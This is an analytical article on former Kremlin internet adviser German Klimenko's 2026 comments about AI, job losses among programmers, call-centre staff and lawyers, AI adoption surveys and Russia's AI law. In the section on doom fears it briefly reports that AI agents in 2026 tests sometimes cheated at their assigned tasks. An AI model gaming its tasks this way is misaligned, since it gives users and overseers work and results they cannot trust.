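# German Klimenko on artificial intelligence, automation and jobs in Russia

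## Who is German Klimenko, and how does he speak about AI?

German Sergeyevich Klimenko (born in Moscow on 7 December 1966) is a Russian internet entrepreneur who advised President Vladimir Putin on internet development from January 2016 to June 2018. He founded LiveInternet, whose visitor counter appears at the bottom of many Russian web pages, and MediaMetrics, a news aggregator that uses social-network data. He now chairs the council of Russia's Digital Economy Development Fund (ФРЦЭ). In the second half of 2026, Russian radio stations and news sites often asked him how artificial intelligence will affect jobs, business and Russia's standing relative to the United States and China. He is easy to confuse with German Gref, the head of Sberbank, who talks to the same press about the same subjects.

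Klimenko studied at the Mozhaysky Military-Space Academy and the Higher School of Economics, and is a software engineer and economist by profession. He came to the Kremlin through the Institute for the Development of the Internet, which began work in April 2015 as a channel between internet companies and the authorities. Klimenko headed its council. According to Turovsky's *Putin's Internet guy* (2016), Putin asked a small group of internet executives that December to name somebody they trusted. Arkady Volozh, the founder of Yandex, pointed at Klimenko, and Putin offered him the job on the spot. Putin signed the order on 4 January 2016. Klimenko promised on the radio station Echo of Moscow to keep to economic matters. The tasks Putin gave him included replacing foreign software with Russian software and taxing sales in foreign app stores, but most of the headlines he made in office were about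 blocking things.

Putin dismissed him on 13 June 2018. The Kremlin gave no reason, as RFE/RL reported in *Putin Fires Internet Adviser, Retains Other Key Aides In Kremlin Personnel Shuffle*, and Klimenko was one of only a few aides Putin did not keep for the new presidential term. Pigman gives the same date in *Who Was German Klimenko and What Does His Dismissal Mean*, and thought the hopes for a freer Russian internet that followed the dismissal were probably misplaced. Klimenko is still introduced on air as a "former presidential adviser", a post he left more than eight years ago and over four years before ChatGPT appeared.

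Klimenko's best credential is his experience running internet businesses. He has run a visitor counter for years, so he knows how web traffic moves, and as a software engineer who owns internet companies, he has some idea of what programmers do. He learned how officials deal with technology from his Kremlin post and the lobbying before it. He liked to tell of a parliamentary deputy behind a law on bloggers who, when Klimenko's side offered to email a better draft, replied that he had no email address. Klimenko is neither a labour economist nor a builder of AI models, so he is an informed outsider on unemployment and on the chips a country needs to train a large model.

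Klimenko also has a personal stake in AI. He owns a business that depends on people visiting websites, so AI could damage it or cut its costs. He chairs a fund named for the development of the digital economy, which gives him a reason to want people to welcome AI. He also enjoys an audience. Turovsky called him a "renowned Internet troll and provocateur", and people in the industry said he loves to shock.

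### A record of short comments

On 15 September 2026 the state news service Vesti published three items with Klimenko within sixteen minutes. *Эксперт допустил, что ИИ вытеснит юристов, занятых бумажной работой* (Балакирев, 2026) dealt with lawyers and call centres. *Эксперт рассказал, могут ли нейросети стать разрушительными для человечества* (Ананьева, 2026) followed nine minutes later and discussed whether neural networks could turn against humanity. The third, *Эксперт оценил "апокалиптические прогнозы" по поводу ИИ* (Ананьева, 2026), covered forecasts of doom. The three items read like parts of one conversation. Two hours after the first item, *ИИ и рынок труда* (Третьяк, 2026) repeated it on the site Regions.ru. A single interview thus seems to have produced at least four pages, which makes Klimenko's body of opinion look much larger in search results than it is.

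The rest of the record is similar, with spots on the Moscow talk station Govorit Moskva and on Business FM, and comments to the news site NEWS.ru. Балабанова (2026) relayed one of these comments in *Кодеры и программисты*, published on Regions.ru on 21 October. Outlets describe him differently. Vesti presents him as chairman of the fund, Govorit Moskva as a former adviser, and Regions.ru as the founder of LiveInternet and MediaMetrics. Only Regions.ru tells its audience that he has a business in the field.

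Klimenko rarely gives data, and the figures he does give are hard to use. In August 2026 he told the Public News Service, a Russian agency, that AI had made or helped to make 30% of top musical works, and that almost half of all fantasy novels come from neural networks. Monavista Daily's *Киберэксперт Клименко* (2026), which relayed the interview, gives no source for either number. It is also unclear which chart, country or publishers he meant. In the same interview he said that an AI built to teach children would do it far better than ordinary teachers. His wording indicates that this system does not exist yet, so the claim is a hunch that nobody can test.

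No comment by Klimenko on AI and jobs from 2016 to 2025 has been found, so there is no earlier forecast about work to compare with what happened. Meduza's *Isolating the RuNet and banning online anonymity* (2018), a review of his public statements in office, covers Telegram, online anonymity, Microsoft and the St Petersburg "troll factory", but not AI or employment. The closest thing to such a forecast is his prediction about the messenger Telegram. In April 2018, when the regulator Roskomnadzor began trying to block it, Klimenko said that it would soon be useful to nobody because officials were leaving it. Meduza noted that Telegram's Russian audience had instead grown since the attempt began, and in September 2026 Vesti still linked to its own Telegram channel directly above Klimenko's remarks on AI. One wrong forecast about a messenger proves little about his judgement of neural networks,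 but it is a fair example of how he speaks, which is briefly, confidently and without numbers.

### What he thinks of the technology

Klimenko speaks favourably of AI. He told Ananyeva that it is "sheer good" for him so far, because it has rid him of an endless amount of empty work and has not taken his job, though he only hopes it won't. He understands people who worry about AI and answers them with the history of the car. When cars appeared, he said, many people probably wondered what they were for, since the horse tram worked quite well. If anyone had told them that cars would one day kill 20,000 people a year in Russia and a million worldwide, humanity might have refused them. Yet people drive calmly today, and by his account AI has come nowhere near such a toll. He allowed one exception, which is hard to reconcile with "sheer good": the use of AI in combat is visibly changing military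 strategy.

The comparison supports his argument less than he seems to want. It shows that people get used to harms they would have rejected if someone had listed them in advance, but not that the harms of AI will be small. On that point, he observes only that they are small today.

In the same interview he said that the risks of AI, as with any new technology, currently fall mainly on investors, because nobody knows how far or for how long it will develop or whether they will get their money back. This is sensible as a remark about investment, but people who lose their jobs also bear a risk. The remark is therefore hard to reconcile with what Балакирев had published a quarter of an hour earlier, where Klimenko said that AI's "victims" now appear faster than anyone can count them, with call-centre staff and lawyers soon to join. Perhaps he regards lost jobs as a normal part of progress, since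 he also hoped for the "usual scenario" in which people move on to more interesting things, but he did not say so, and two news items are too little evidence to tell. His tone has stayed much the same since. On 7 December, in Говорит Москва's *Герман Клименко призвал не ждать катаклизмов в сфере IT в следующем году* (2026), he spoke of an "industrial revolution" already under way and told listeners to expect a lot of hard work and no cataclysms.

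He largely dismisses the fear that AI will destroy humanity. He told Ананьева that it reminds him of a film clip in which peasants cross themselves as a locomotive passes, because people who do not understand how something works prophesy the end. A day earlier, after the head of the American AI company Anthropic had called for slower development of the most powerful models, he said that humanity is far more likely to burn in "atomic fire" than to be killed by AI, though he did not rule out the latter (Говорит Москва, *Герман Клименко*, 2026). He gave no estimate of either risk. His most substantive argument, in the other interview with Ананьева, is that neural networks do not set their own goals because there is nowhere for goals to come from. A person presses the button, he argues, and the system has only the morals its trainers put in. This account is too simple. In tests from 2026, AI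 agents sometimes cheated at their assigned tasks, and some models did so more often than others. The differences between models fit his view that training matters, but training evidently also produces behaviour that the user did not ask for.

### Search engines, mail and his own trade

People can be wrong to fear a new technology and still be right to worry about the businesses it may replace. Klimenko is less reassuring about that second concern, and his clearest statement is about the industry he knows best. In August 2026 he said that neural networks are pushing out search engines, mail programs and planners. RuNews24.ru's *Герман Клименко заявил о «смерти» классического интернета из-за нейросетей* (2026) reported this on 12 August under a headline about the "death" of the classic internet. VSE42.RU's *Конец эпохи* (2026) published a fuller version a day later, crediting Pravda.Ru with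 the original.

In the fuller version, Klimenko says neural networks are becoming the new way into the digital world. Search engines are losing traffic, he argues, because people find a finished answer easier to use than a page of links. Stack Overflow (where programmers answer each other's questions), the question site Quora and the picture library Shutterstock are losing visitors because people now generate the code and images themselves. Clients can get texts and software faster and more cheaply from AI than from freelancers. AI also sorts mail, summarizes long letters, fills in the calendar and can even write replies. It replaces human translators, takes over the best functions of customer-management software, and steers what shoppers choose on online marketplaces. He adds that the old services will lose a lot of ground but not disappear completely, a qualification the headlines left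 out.

Klimenko's point about traffic broadly holds up. ComNews' *От SEO к GEO* (2026), published on 11 August, reported that AI had reduced both the traffic and the share prices of Stack Overflow, Quora, Shutterstock and several similar companies, and that the same trend was visible in Russia. Klimenko named three of those companies within two days of the article, so he may well have been commenting on the same news, in which case the two are not independent evidence. Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026) provides better support. It cites measurements by the analytics firm Chartbeat showing that Google Search sent publishers 34% less traffic than a year before. Over two years, small publishers lost 60% of their visitors from search, medium ones 47% and large ones 22%.

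Those figures also show where his wording is inaccurate. Google sends fewer people to other websites because it now uses AI to answer their questions on its own page, so it has kept its users while those websites have lost visitors. Similarly, a mail program that sorts letters and drafts replies does more for its owner than before, and people still need somewhere to receive their mail. Klimenko offered no figures for mail. A more careful version of his claim would be that AI takes visitors from sites that relied on search traffic, and work from the people who produced their content.

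That version of the prediction concerns Klimenko's own business. RuNews24.ru introduced him as the owner of LiveInternet, while VSE42.RU mentioned only his old Kremlin post. LiveInternet counts visits to web pages, so it has less to count when people stop visiting them. Because he is predicting trouble for his own trade, the prediction is a little more believable than his praise of AI in general. Few people in Russia are better placed to publish numbers on how traffic has shifted, but the reports of his remarks contain none.

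### Displacement, automation risk and adoption

Talk of AI "replacing" people covers several things that need separate names. Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine now does the work. Klimenko has not been displaced, since he says AI took over many of his tasks but he kept his position. An example of displacement is a call-centre worker whose employer installs a voice robot and closes the post. Freelancers are harder to classify, because a translator whose clients stop getting in touch has lost work without being dismissed, and a count of dismissals will miss the case.

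Automation risk is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do. *Риски внедрения искусственного интеллекта для занятости в России* (Капелюшников, 2026), a Higher School of Economics paper, is the fullest attempt to estimate this for Russia. It scores detailed occupations for the potential impact of AI, and is the first study in the Russian literature to do so. A high score means that AI could do much of the work, not that workers will be dismissed, because an employer may not have the money for the system, or may keep the staff and ask them to do more.

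The adoption rate is the share of firms or agencies that use AI, and it depends heavily on what counts as use. Surveys of workers have the same problem. BFM.ru's *Оплачивает ли бизнес ИИ-сервисы своим сотрудникам?* (2026) cites two. In February 2026 the job site hh.ru found that 27% of employed people used neural networks for their work, and in August the job service Avito Rabota and the online school Netology put the figure at almost half. Use may have grown that fast in six months, or the pollsters may have asked different people different questions. A firm where one clerk pastes letters into a chatbot and a firm that has handed its whole call centre to a machine can both report using AI, though only the second has displaced workers.

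## Which occupations does he say AI will replace, and does the evidence agree?

Klimenko says AI has hurt or will soon hurt four groups: programmers, couriers, call-centre staff and lawyers who do only paperwork. His claims about teaching, music and novels also imply trouble for people who work in those fields. He has explained his reasoning at any length only for programmers, in an interview with NEWS.ru that two other outlets relayed on 21 October 2026.

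### Programmers and coders

Klimenko says today's surplus of IT workers began as a shortage, according to Илюхин's (2026) Vesti article *Бизнесмен Клименко оценил, насколько востребованы программисты в России*. Businesses suddenly wanted programmers and software, and the war in Ukraine drained staff away. The state spent heavily on training, the excitement drove up pay, and the field ended up with too many people. He says the market is now "shedding an inefficient resource" and the industry is back where it was before the "mass hysteria" about IT.

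AI comes in only at the end of this account. Klimenko says it has made coders unnecessary, by which he means people who write code from someone else's algorithms. Programmers, he says, "aren't going anywhere". He did not define a programmer, but he said the industry still needs knowledge, skills and understanding, so he presumably means someone who understands the problem and designs the solution. The definition of a coder appears in Балабанова's report of the interview. Vesti left it out, so its report says AI has made "developers" unnecessary, which is a far bigger claim. Балабанова's version is probably the right one, because even in Vesti's quotation he goes on to say that coders are the ones nobody needs.

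The evidence supports the early steps of Klimenko's account fairly well. Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had left Russia and not come back. The state did expand training, but its federal project for digital-economy staff began in 2018, well before the full-scale invasion, so Klimenko's order of events is slightly oversimplified. In Kommersant's *Искусственный интеллект реорганизовал естественный отбор* (2026), Ilona Yuzhakova of the online marketplace Klumba gives much the same explanation as Klimenko, saying that people retrained en masse during the shortage and supply now exceeds demand.

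The boom in IT pay has also ended. Median IT pay was 183,000 rubles a month in 2025, the same as a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian IT Wages Stagnate as Growth Falls Behind Inflation* (2026). Сарычева (2026), in *Перегрелся и остыл*, put pay growth in mid-2026 at 3.9% against inflation of 5.31%, so pay fell in real terms.

### How crowded is the market?

The figure that Russian media quoted most in October came from ЦМАКП, a Moscow economic forecasting centre. CNews reported in *У программистов тяжелые времена* (2026) that more than six people compete for each IT vacancy, up from about three. Demand for rank-and-file programmers fell by 47% and for software testers by 55%. CNews presented the ratio as a figure for 2026, but the underlying study, Артёменко's *Рынок ИТ-специалистов в 2020–2025 годах* (2026), covers 2020–2025 and appeared in its journal's first issue of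 2026. The ratio therefore describes the market of a year or more ago.

Newer figures are much worse. SecurityLab's *IT, каким мы его знали, больше не существует* (2026) reports that the job site HeadHunter's index stood at 32.6 CVs per IT vacancy in November 2026, up from 10.3 in January 2025. HeadHunter calls competition "extremely high" from 12 upwards, and the average for all fields was 9.6. The index was already above ЦМАКП's six at the start of 2025, so the two series evidently count different things and don't form a single trend, though both point in the same direction.

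HeadHunter's figures also show where the crowding came from. In the year to November, IT vacancies fell by 34% while the number of active CVs grew by 9%. If no extra CVs had appeared, the ratio would still have risen by half. Klimenko's account is mostly about a surplus of people, and training may well explain why the market was full to begin with. The past year's change came mainly from employers who stopped advertising. (Сарычева reported a 69% rise in the number of IT specialists looking for work, which would suit Klimenko better but is hard to square with HeadHunter's 9%.)

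A fall in vacancies also doesn't prove that workers were displaced. According to the abstract of Артёменко's paper, the number of IT specialists in Russia grew over the first half of the 2020s even as the balance of supply and demand shifted. SecurityLab notes that in the first half of 2026, employers increasingly filled gaps by spreading duties among existing staff and promoting from within, as well as by automating.

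### How much of this is AI?

Artyomenko names two causes: language models that take over routine coding, and a marked slowdown in the development of new software. Klimenko mentions only the first, but the second fits the timing better. Kommersant reported that IT vacancies fell 36% in the year to summer 2025, when AI agents were much weaker than they are now. For most of that year the Bank of Russia's key rate was 21%, which made borrowing for new projects very expensive.

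In February 2026, the software association РУССОФТ said in *Ассоциация «РУССОФТ» анализирует тренды в ИТ-бизнесе на 2026 год* (2026) that defence spending and high interest rates had cooled the economy and sharply reduced what businesses could buy, and that the first wave of replacing foreign software was subsiding. Artem Geller, quoted in the *Аргументы и факты* article *Эксперт назвал причину уменьшения количества рабочих мест для программистов* (2026), blamed the fall in programming jobs on both AI and falling profits.

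Lenta.ru's *В России резко упала потребность в одной категории работников* (2026) cites the Association of Innovative Regions of Russia, which found that IT vacancies fell by 32.5% in twelve months. Their share of all vacancies for highly qualified staff fell from 13.7% to 12%. If both figures count the same vacancies, openings in the other highly qualified professions must have fallen by about a fifth, so roughly two thirds of the IT decline was common to those professions too. AI is a plausible cause of part of the remaining third, as is the end of the import-replacement boom. This estimate is crude, and AI may also have reduced vacancies in the other professions, but it is hard to attribute the whole decline in IT to AI alone from these figures.

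The pattern is similar in Tatarstan, where IT vacancies fell by 44% over a year and those for personnel managers and coaches fell by 46%, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Are IT specialists no longer in demand among Tatarstan employers?* The second drop may have little to do with AI, since employers who have stopped hiring have little need for recruiters.

The two causes may also reinforce each other, as the entrepreneur Alexander Byndyu argued in a column of 2 December that SecurityLab summarizes. Firms cut their development budgets, and engineers with 10 to 15 years' experience come onto the market and accept worse terms. Meanwhile, some customers build their own software with AI. Byndyu expects competition for jobs to keep rising even after the economy improves. His evidence is anecdotal, such as a developer who used to count on 500,000 rubles and is now offered 100,000–150,000 for a one-off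 task. Labour minister Anton Kotyakov, by contrast, said in June that the IT staff shortage had eased but that this might be temporary, as CNews reported in *В России снизился дефицит кадров в ИТ-отрасли* (2026). HeadHunter's index then rose every month from July to November, which so far supports Byndyu's view.

### Call centres, lawyers and couriers

Klimenko named the other three occupations in a single remark about AI's "victims", which Balakirev reported on 15 September. He limited the forecast for lawyers to "not all, but a large part" of those who handle only paperwork, and gave no numbers or dates for any of the three groups.

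The Swedish payments firm Klarna has already tried what Klimenko predicts for call centres. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again.

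*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer was introducing an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and beginners gained the most. An employer can use this gain to answer more customers or to employ fewer people, and the study does not show which will happen. Neither example comes from Russia, so Klimenko's forecast for Russian call centres is plausible but untested.

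The best evidence on lawyers concerns individual tasks. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) gave 127 American law students six legal assignments and randomly varied whether they used AI. The tools made the students considerably more productive on most assignments and often improved their work, though one of the two tools also introduced more invented material. These results support Klimenko's view that AI can do much of the paperwork, but they don't show how many lawyers a firm will keep.

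In January 2017 Vadim Kulik, then a deputy chairman at Sberbank, said that a system for writing court claims would free up about 3,000 posts at the bank. Klimenko's forecast is therefore an old one in Russia, and for the most standardized documents it was partly true before chatbots existed. It is also modest, because it covers only lawyers who do nothing but paperwork, and many lawyers also advise clients, negotiate or appear in court.

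Klimenko's claim is weakest for couriers. He said that AI has already come for them, but a language model cannot deliver groceries. Replacing a courier takes a robot that people must build, maintain and get across snowy pavements. Yandex has run small delivery robots in Moscow for several years and in 2025 announced plans for about 20,000 of them by the end of 2027. The plan is serious, but it is not evidence that couriers have already lost work. Klimenko may have meant these robots, or the software that assigns couriers their routes, which changes the job without eliminating it.

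### Teachers, music and novels

Researchers can't test the children's AI teacher that Klimenko imagined in August, but they have tested simpler AI tutors. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic from a specially designed AI tutor at home and another in a well-taught class. The students learned more from the tutor, and in less time. However, these were motivated university students, and the experiment covered two lessons.

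A trial with schoolchildren was less encouraging. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, followed nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version designed to give hints, or with no AI. Pupils using either version did much better on the practice work. In the exam, which they took without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well. The results support the part of Klimenko's claim that design matters, but neither version led to better exam results than ordinary teaching, and teachers taught the lesson in every group.

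*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British education company Eedi, offers the closest comparison between AI and people. It reports a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Pupils who chatted with the AI solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who chatted with human tutors. A human tutor checked every AI message before it was sent. So a purpose-built AI can match or beat a person at one part of teaching, helping a pupil through a mathematics problem by text. The claim "far better than ordinary teachers" needs evidence from trials that last a school year or have AI teach a class of eight-year-olds without a human teacher, and none of the trials here did either.

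His figure for music, that AI made or helped to make 30% of top works, looks like a statistic about uploads rather than hits. The French streaming service Deezer, which scans new tracks for signs of AI, said in November 2025 that it was receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34% of all uploads. Those tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged up to 70% of their plays to be fraudulent, meaning that they came from bots. The shares of uploads and listening may well have grown since. If Klimenko meant uploads, 30% is about right but "top" is wrong. If he meant hits, "helped to make" could cover any song whose producer used AI to clean up a vocal, and Deezer's scan for fully generated tracks would not catch those. In that case his claim is unproven, and we could infer very little from it about musicians' jobs.

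The same ambiguity undermines his claim that neural networks write almost half of all fantasy novels. He could have meant manuscripts, titles on a self-publishing site or books that people buy. A surge in machine-written titles is plausible, because Amazon limited authors to three new self-published books a day as early as September 2023. But that limit doesn't show what share of fantasy is machine-written, let alone Russian fantasy, so the number should not be repeated as a fact. In the same interview, as Monavista Daily relayed it, Klimenko brought up the opinion that creativity does not exist and that all people are "mechanical".

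### Victims in September, safe in October

In September Klimenko listed programmers first among the workers whose jobs AI threatened. Five weeks later he said that programmers would not disappear. Read charitably, he meant coders in September and did not distinguish them from programmers because the comment was short. Some of the hiring evidence fits that distinction. Alexei Zakharov, the head of the job site SuperJob, told Lenta.ru that juniors are struggling most because they are easier to replace than seniors. The analyst Karina Ostronosova estimates that only 10–11% of IT vacancies are for newcomers, according to Крачун's *Диплома и базовых навыков уже недостаточно* (2026). Employers can still spend months looking for someone to design a security system.

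Other evidence does not fit Klimenko's distinction. In July, the recruiter Garri Muradyan said in Говорит Москва's *HR-эксперт констатировал «серьёзный спад» спроса на IT-специалистов* that large Russian technology groups had cut team leads and senior staff as well over the past year. Klimenko's distinction implies that these people are safe from AI, though budget cuts may better explain why they lost their jobs. Убодоев (2026) reported for Business FM, in *IT-компании*, that IT firms consider ordinary coders "and other programmers" increasingly unnecessary and expect to want operators who manage groups of AI agents.

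The distinction made most sense when AI completed functions that a person had already specified. AI agents now often finish whole software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks involve breaking down the problem, choosing tools and deciding what to test, all of which Klimenko assigns to the programmer. Andrei Gulidin, a manager at the Russian IT group T1, told Sib.fm (*Программист плюс ИИ*, 2026) that AI can already write programs on its own, while people remain responsible for the result. Черкесова, in *Разработчики будут реже писать код через 3–5 лет*, similarly describes a future in which developers set up agents and check their work. On this view, programmers keep their jobs but hand over much of the design as well as the coding, while still deciding what to build and taking responsibility if it fails.

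It is still unclear how many programmers will be needed. Muradyan, a recruiter, says that one employee with AI can do the work of five. That is a round number, but if it is even half right, many programmers could lose their jobs even if the occupation survives, unless cheaper software creates a great deal of new demand. The person who understands the problem also does not have to be a programmer. Byndyu tells of a client who dropped his developers a year ago to build the software himself with AI. The IT firms expected him to return once he saw the quality of the code, but he mainly needed a tool that worked, and he already knew what it had to do.

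## How fast does he think AI is spreading in Russia, and will it cause unemployment?

Klimenko thinks AI is taking people's work faster than any earlier technology did, but he has never given a figure for the speed. He does not appear to have forecast the unemployment rate either. His fullest statement on the subject is four sentences long and comes from the Vesti interview of 15 September, which Balakirev wrote up.

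### An argument that needs a ceiling

Set out step by step, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every innovation in history has created new jobs.
2. It has always done so gradually.
3. AI is moving so fast that nobody has time to count its victims.
4. Klimenko nevertheless hopes for the "usual scenario", in which humanity "hits a ceiling" in developing AI, masters it, and moves on to far more important and interesting things.

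Klimenko's hope does not follow from his premises. History is reassuring only if AI behaves like earlier technologies, and he has just said that its speed makes it different. His argument would hold if AI reached a ceiling, because the list of tasks it can do would stop growing and new kinds of work would have time to appear. But he gives no reason to expect a ceiling, and he told Ananyeva the same day that nobody knows how far or for how long AI will develop.

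He also understates how much earlier automation hurt workers. Britain had more than 200,000 handloom weavers in the 1820s, and power looms had destroyed most of their trade by the 1850s. New jobs did appear, but they often went to other people in other towns.

AI's progress in 2026 shows no sign of reaching a limit. AI agents, which were much weaker in mid-2025, can now finish a programmer's whole day of work. Klimenko told Говорит Москва on 7 December that AI's abilities are growing before our eyes, and that he is more impressed that it solves real mathematical problems than that it replaces programmers.

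A ceiling on the technology's progress might matter less than he thinks, though, because AI's effect on jobs depends mainly on how fast firms adopt it. Employers take years to start using what already exists, so people could go on losing jobs long after AI stopped improving. Slow adoption could also give workers time to adjust, even if AI never stops improving.

### The year-2000 comparison

Klimenko's December forecast of an "industrial revolution" with much hard work and no cataclysms is mainly about computer security, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a forecast that jobs are safe. He was responding to that day's warning from Yury Maksimov, co-founder of the Russian security company Positive Technologies, that a "digital collapse" could begin as early as February or March. Maksimov proposed building a "Noah's ark". Klimenko replied that some people expect today's market for cryptography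 to collapse, and that he treats this with healthy scepticism because it reminds him of the year 2000. "The problem existed, but it was solved," he said.

He was referring to the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers spent years finding and fixing the affected systems, and little went wrong when the date changed. The comparison suits encryption fairly well, because the danger is again real, engineers broadly know the remedy, and most of the work is the tedious task of finding every old system and replacing part of it. Klimenko may have had in mind two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old encryption standard. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents found them with human guidance. The American standards agency NIST stopped approving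 new signatures with keys that short after 2013, so careful organisations replaced them long ago.

The comparison with the year-2000 problem is weaker in other respects. The deadline for that problem was known decades ahead, companies could test their repairs by setting a computer's clock forward, and nobody was trying to make the bug worse. Codebreakers can keep a discovery secret, or store encrypted messages now and read them later. AI also keeps improving, so a repair that holds in 2027 may not hold in 2029.

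The comparison with the year-2000 problem hardly works for employment. That problem created temporary work for programmers, but a call-centre worker whose job is automated does not get it back once the engineers have finished.

### How many Russian firms use AI?

Klimenko's view of how fast AI is spreading in Russia is hard to test because he has given no figure for the share of firms or agencies that use it. Estimates of that share from two Russian surveys differ by a factor of about five.

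The lower figure comes from the Labour Ministry's research institute, which presented its results in May 2026 at the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. *ИИ готовит почву для увольнений* (Vyzhutovich, 2026), a column in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that about 5–6% of Russian companies use AI. The share was highest in wholesale trade (13.3%), followed by education (12%) and IT (11%).

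The higher figure is from Larisa Smirnykh, an economist at the Higher School of Economics (HSE). She used 2022 and 2023 surveys of nearly 1,800 enterprises and found that 29% had adopted AI, according to HSE's *Artificial Intelligence Transforms Employment in Russian Companies*. Her data are about three years older than the institute's results, so growth in AI adoption cannot explain why her figure is higher.

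Some of the difference must come from the industries each survey covered. Smirnykh covered seven, including finance, manufacturing and business services, and left out farming, schools and hospitals. But if no industry in the institute's survey exceeded 13.3%, no mix of them could produce 29%. The rest of the difference must come from the size of the firms or from what each survey counted as AI. The institute's 11% for IT companies suggests a strict definition, since it is hard to believe that nine in ten Russian IT firms had no employee using a chatbot in 2026. The institute may have counted only systems that companies had formally installed.

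HSE's international comparison has the same weakness. It puts Russia above the European Union (22%) and slightly below the United States (33%), with India at 59% and Singapore at 53%. The figures for India and Singapore match those in a 2023 IBM survey of companies with more than 1,000 employees, while Smirnykh's sample included firms with fewer than 100. Eurostat, which surveys EU firms with ten or more employees, found that only 8% used AI in 2023. Russia's place in the "top ten" is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is spreading there. According to Business FM, speakers at a Russian security conference in September 2026 agreed that the country lags behind the United States and China in both adopting and developing AI.

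Smirnykh's study is more useful on staffing because she measured changes in the number of employees. Firms that adopted AI had on average 0.79% fewer staff than a year before, or about eight fewer jobs in every thousand. The number fell by 2.08% at large firms and 1.26% at small ones, but rose by 2.96% at medium-sized ones, which were expanding and needed people for new tasks. Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, so AI need not have caused all of these changes, and the data predate today's AI agents. Among firms without AI, 51% said they didn't need it and 30% said it cost too much, which suggests that Russian firms are not rushing to adopt it.

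### The AI law, and who gains from it

Klimenko has said little about how ministries use AI. The closest he has come is an interview about Russia's framework law on AI. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reported that the State Duma passed the law on 8 July 2026, a day after its first reading. According to Business FM's summary of his view the next day, the law is not about Yandex and Sber (formerly Sberbank) monopolizing the market, because large companies get only critical infrastructure and everybody else got all they wanted. The headline added that Russia will have no state AI called "Max". He presumably meant the messenger of that name, which the government promotes heavily.

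The law covers only large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It favours two kinds. A "sovereign" model must come from a Russian company that can reproduce the whole development process itself. A "national" model may include foreign components if they carry an open licence, so a firm can build one on China's DeepSeek or Qwen (Denuo, *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Both kinds must process and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a check that they conform with "traditional" values. In return, their developers can receive state support and may train on publicly available copyrighted works, apparently without paying for them.

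Klimenko is largely right about smaller firms. The final text dropped a ban on cross-border AI services and the rules on liability. It also made labelling AI-made content optional, and the law does not cover narrow systems such as a shop's recommendation engine. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that it does not prohibit foreign models. A small company can keep using ChatGPT if it follows the separate law on personal data. However, "everybody else" can hardly include writers and musicians, whose work developers may now use for training.

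His claim that large companies get "only" critical infrastructure is less well supported. It resembles how www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) describes the June draft, but the law itself sets no such limit and lets the government decide where only sovereign or national models may operate. Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) summarizes the official explanation, which gives state information systems as an example. Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list could be longer. Klimenko made his claim before officials had this power, so he was predicting how they would use it.

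Not everyone shares Klimenko's calm about monopoly. Critics of the bill said it could entrench the largest players, according to Business FM's *Касперская раскритиковала доработанный законопроект об ИИ* (2026), though some companies preferred it to the earlier version. The law firm Firm.One argued in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) that training a large model already takes so much money, data and computing power that competition officials could find its developers dominant. State support and reserved areas of use make this more likely. Dominance is legal in Russia unless it is abused, and Firm.One sells advice on this problem, but its reasoning is sound, because even a law that isn't about monopoly can favour the few companies that can afford to qualify.

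The law does not create a state AI, but its definition of a Russian company includes companies that the state controls. The state owns just over half of Sberbank, which makes the GigaChat model, so in that sense Russia already has a state AI.

Judging by the law's timetable, the government seems to be in no hurry. President Putin signed the law in July and most of it took effect on 1 September 2026, but the power to require Russian models begins only on 1 March 2027. Systems already running by then have until September 2032 to comply, if they keep their data in Russia. The detailed rules may be less generous than the law. In late November an expert told Business FM that a new document from the digital ministry could slow Russian models down with bureaucracy.

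### Does 7.5% mean 75 workers in a thousand, or four?

The Labour Ministry's institute also estimated that about 7.5% of workers may soon lose their usual posts, but it surveyed only companies that already use AI.

If the 7.5% applies to all employed Russians, 75 in every 1,000 may lose their posts. It may instead apply only to the staff of firms that use AI. If those firms employ 5–6% of workers, just as they make up 5–6% of companies, then 50 to 60 in every 1,000 workers are employed there, and only about four of them may lose their posts.

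Vyzhutovich gives the base as "all employed", so the figure to use is 75. The confusion comes from a second set of figures, which covers staff at firms that use AI. For these staff, the institute put the risk of replacement at 82% for clerks, 60% for highly qualified specialists and 37% for unskilled labourers.

The two sets of figures are consistent only if AI-using firms are much larger than average. Weighted by Russia's mix of occupations in 2025, the institute's risks average about 56%. If the institute got its 7.5% by multiplying that risk by the share of people who work at AI-using firms, those firms must employ about 13% of the workforce. That is plausible, since big companies tend to adopt AI first, but the column doesn't explain the calculation. The regional estimates are also suspiciously similar, from 7% in Chechnya to 8.06% in the Amur region. Adoption surely differs more between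 Chechnya and Moscow (7.87%) than these estimates do, so the institute may have applied national risks to each region's mix of jobs.

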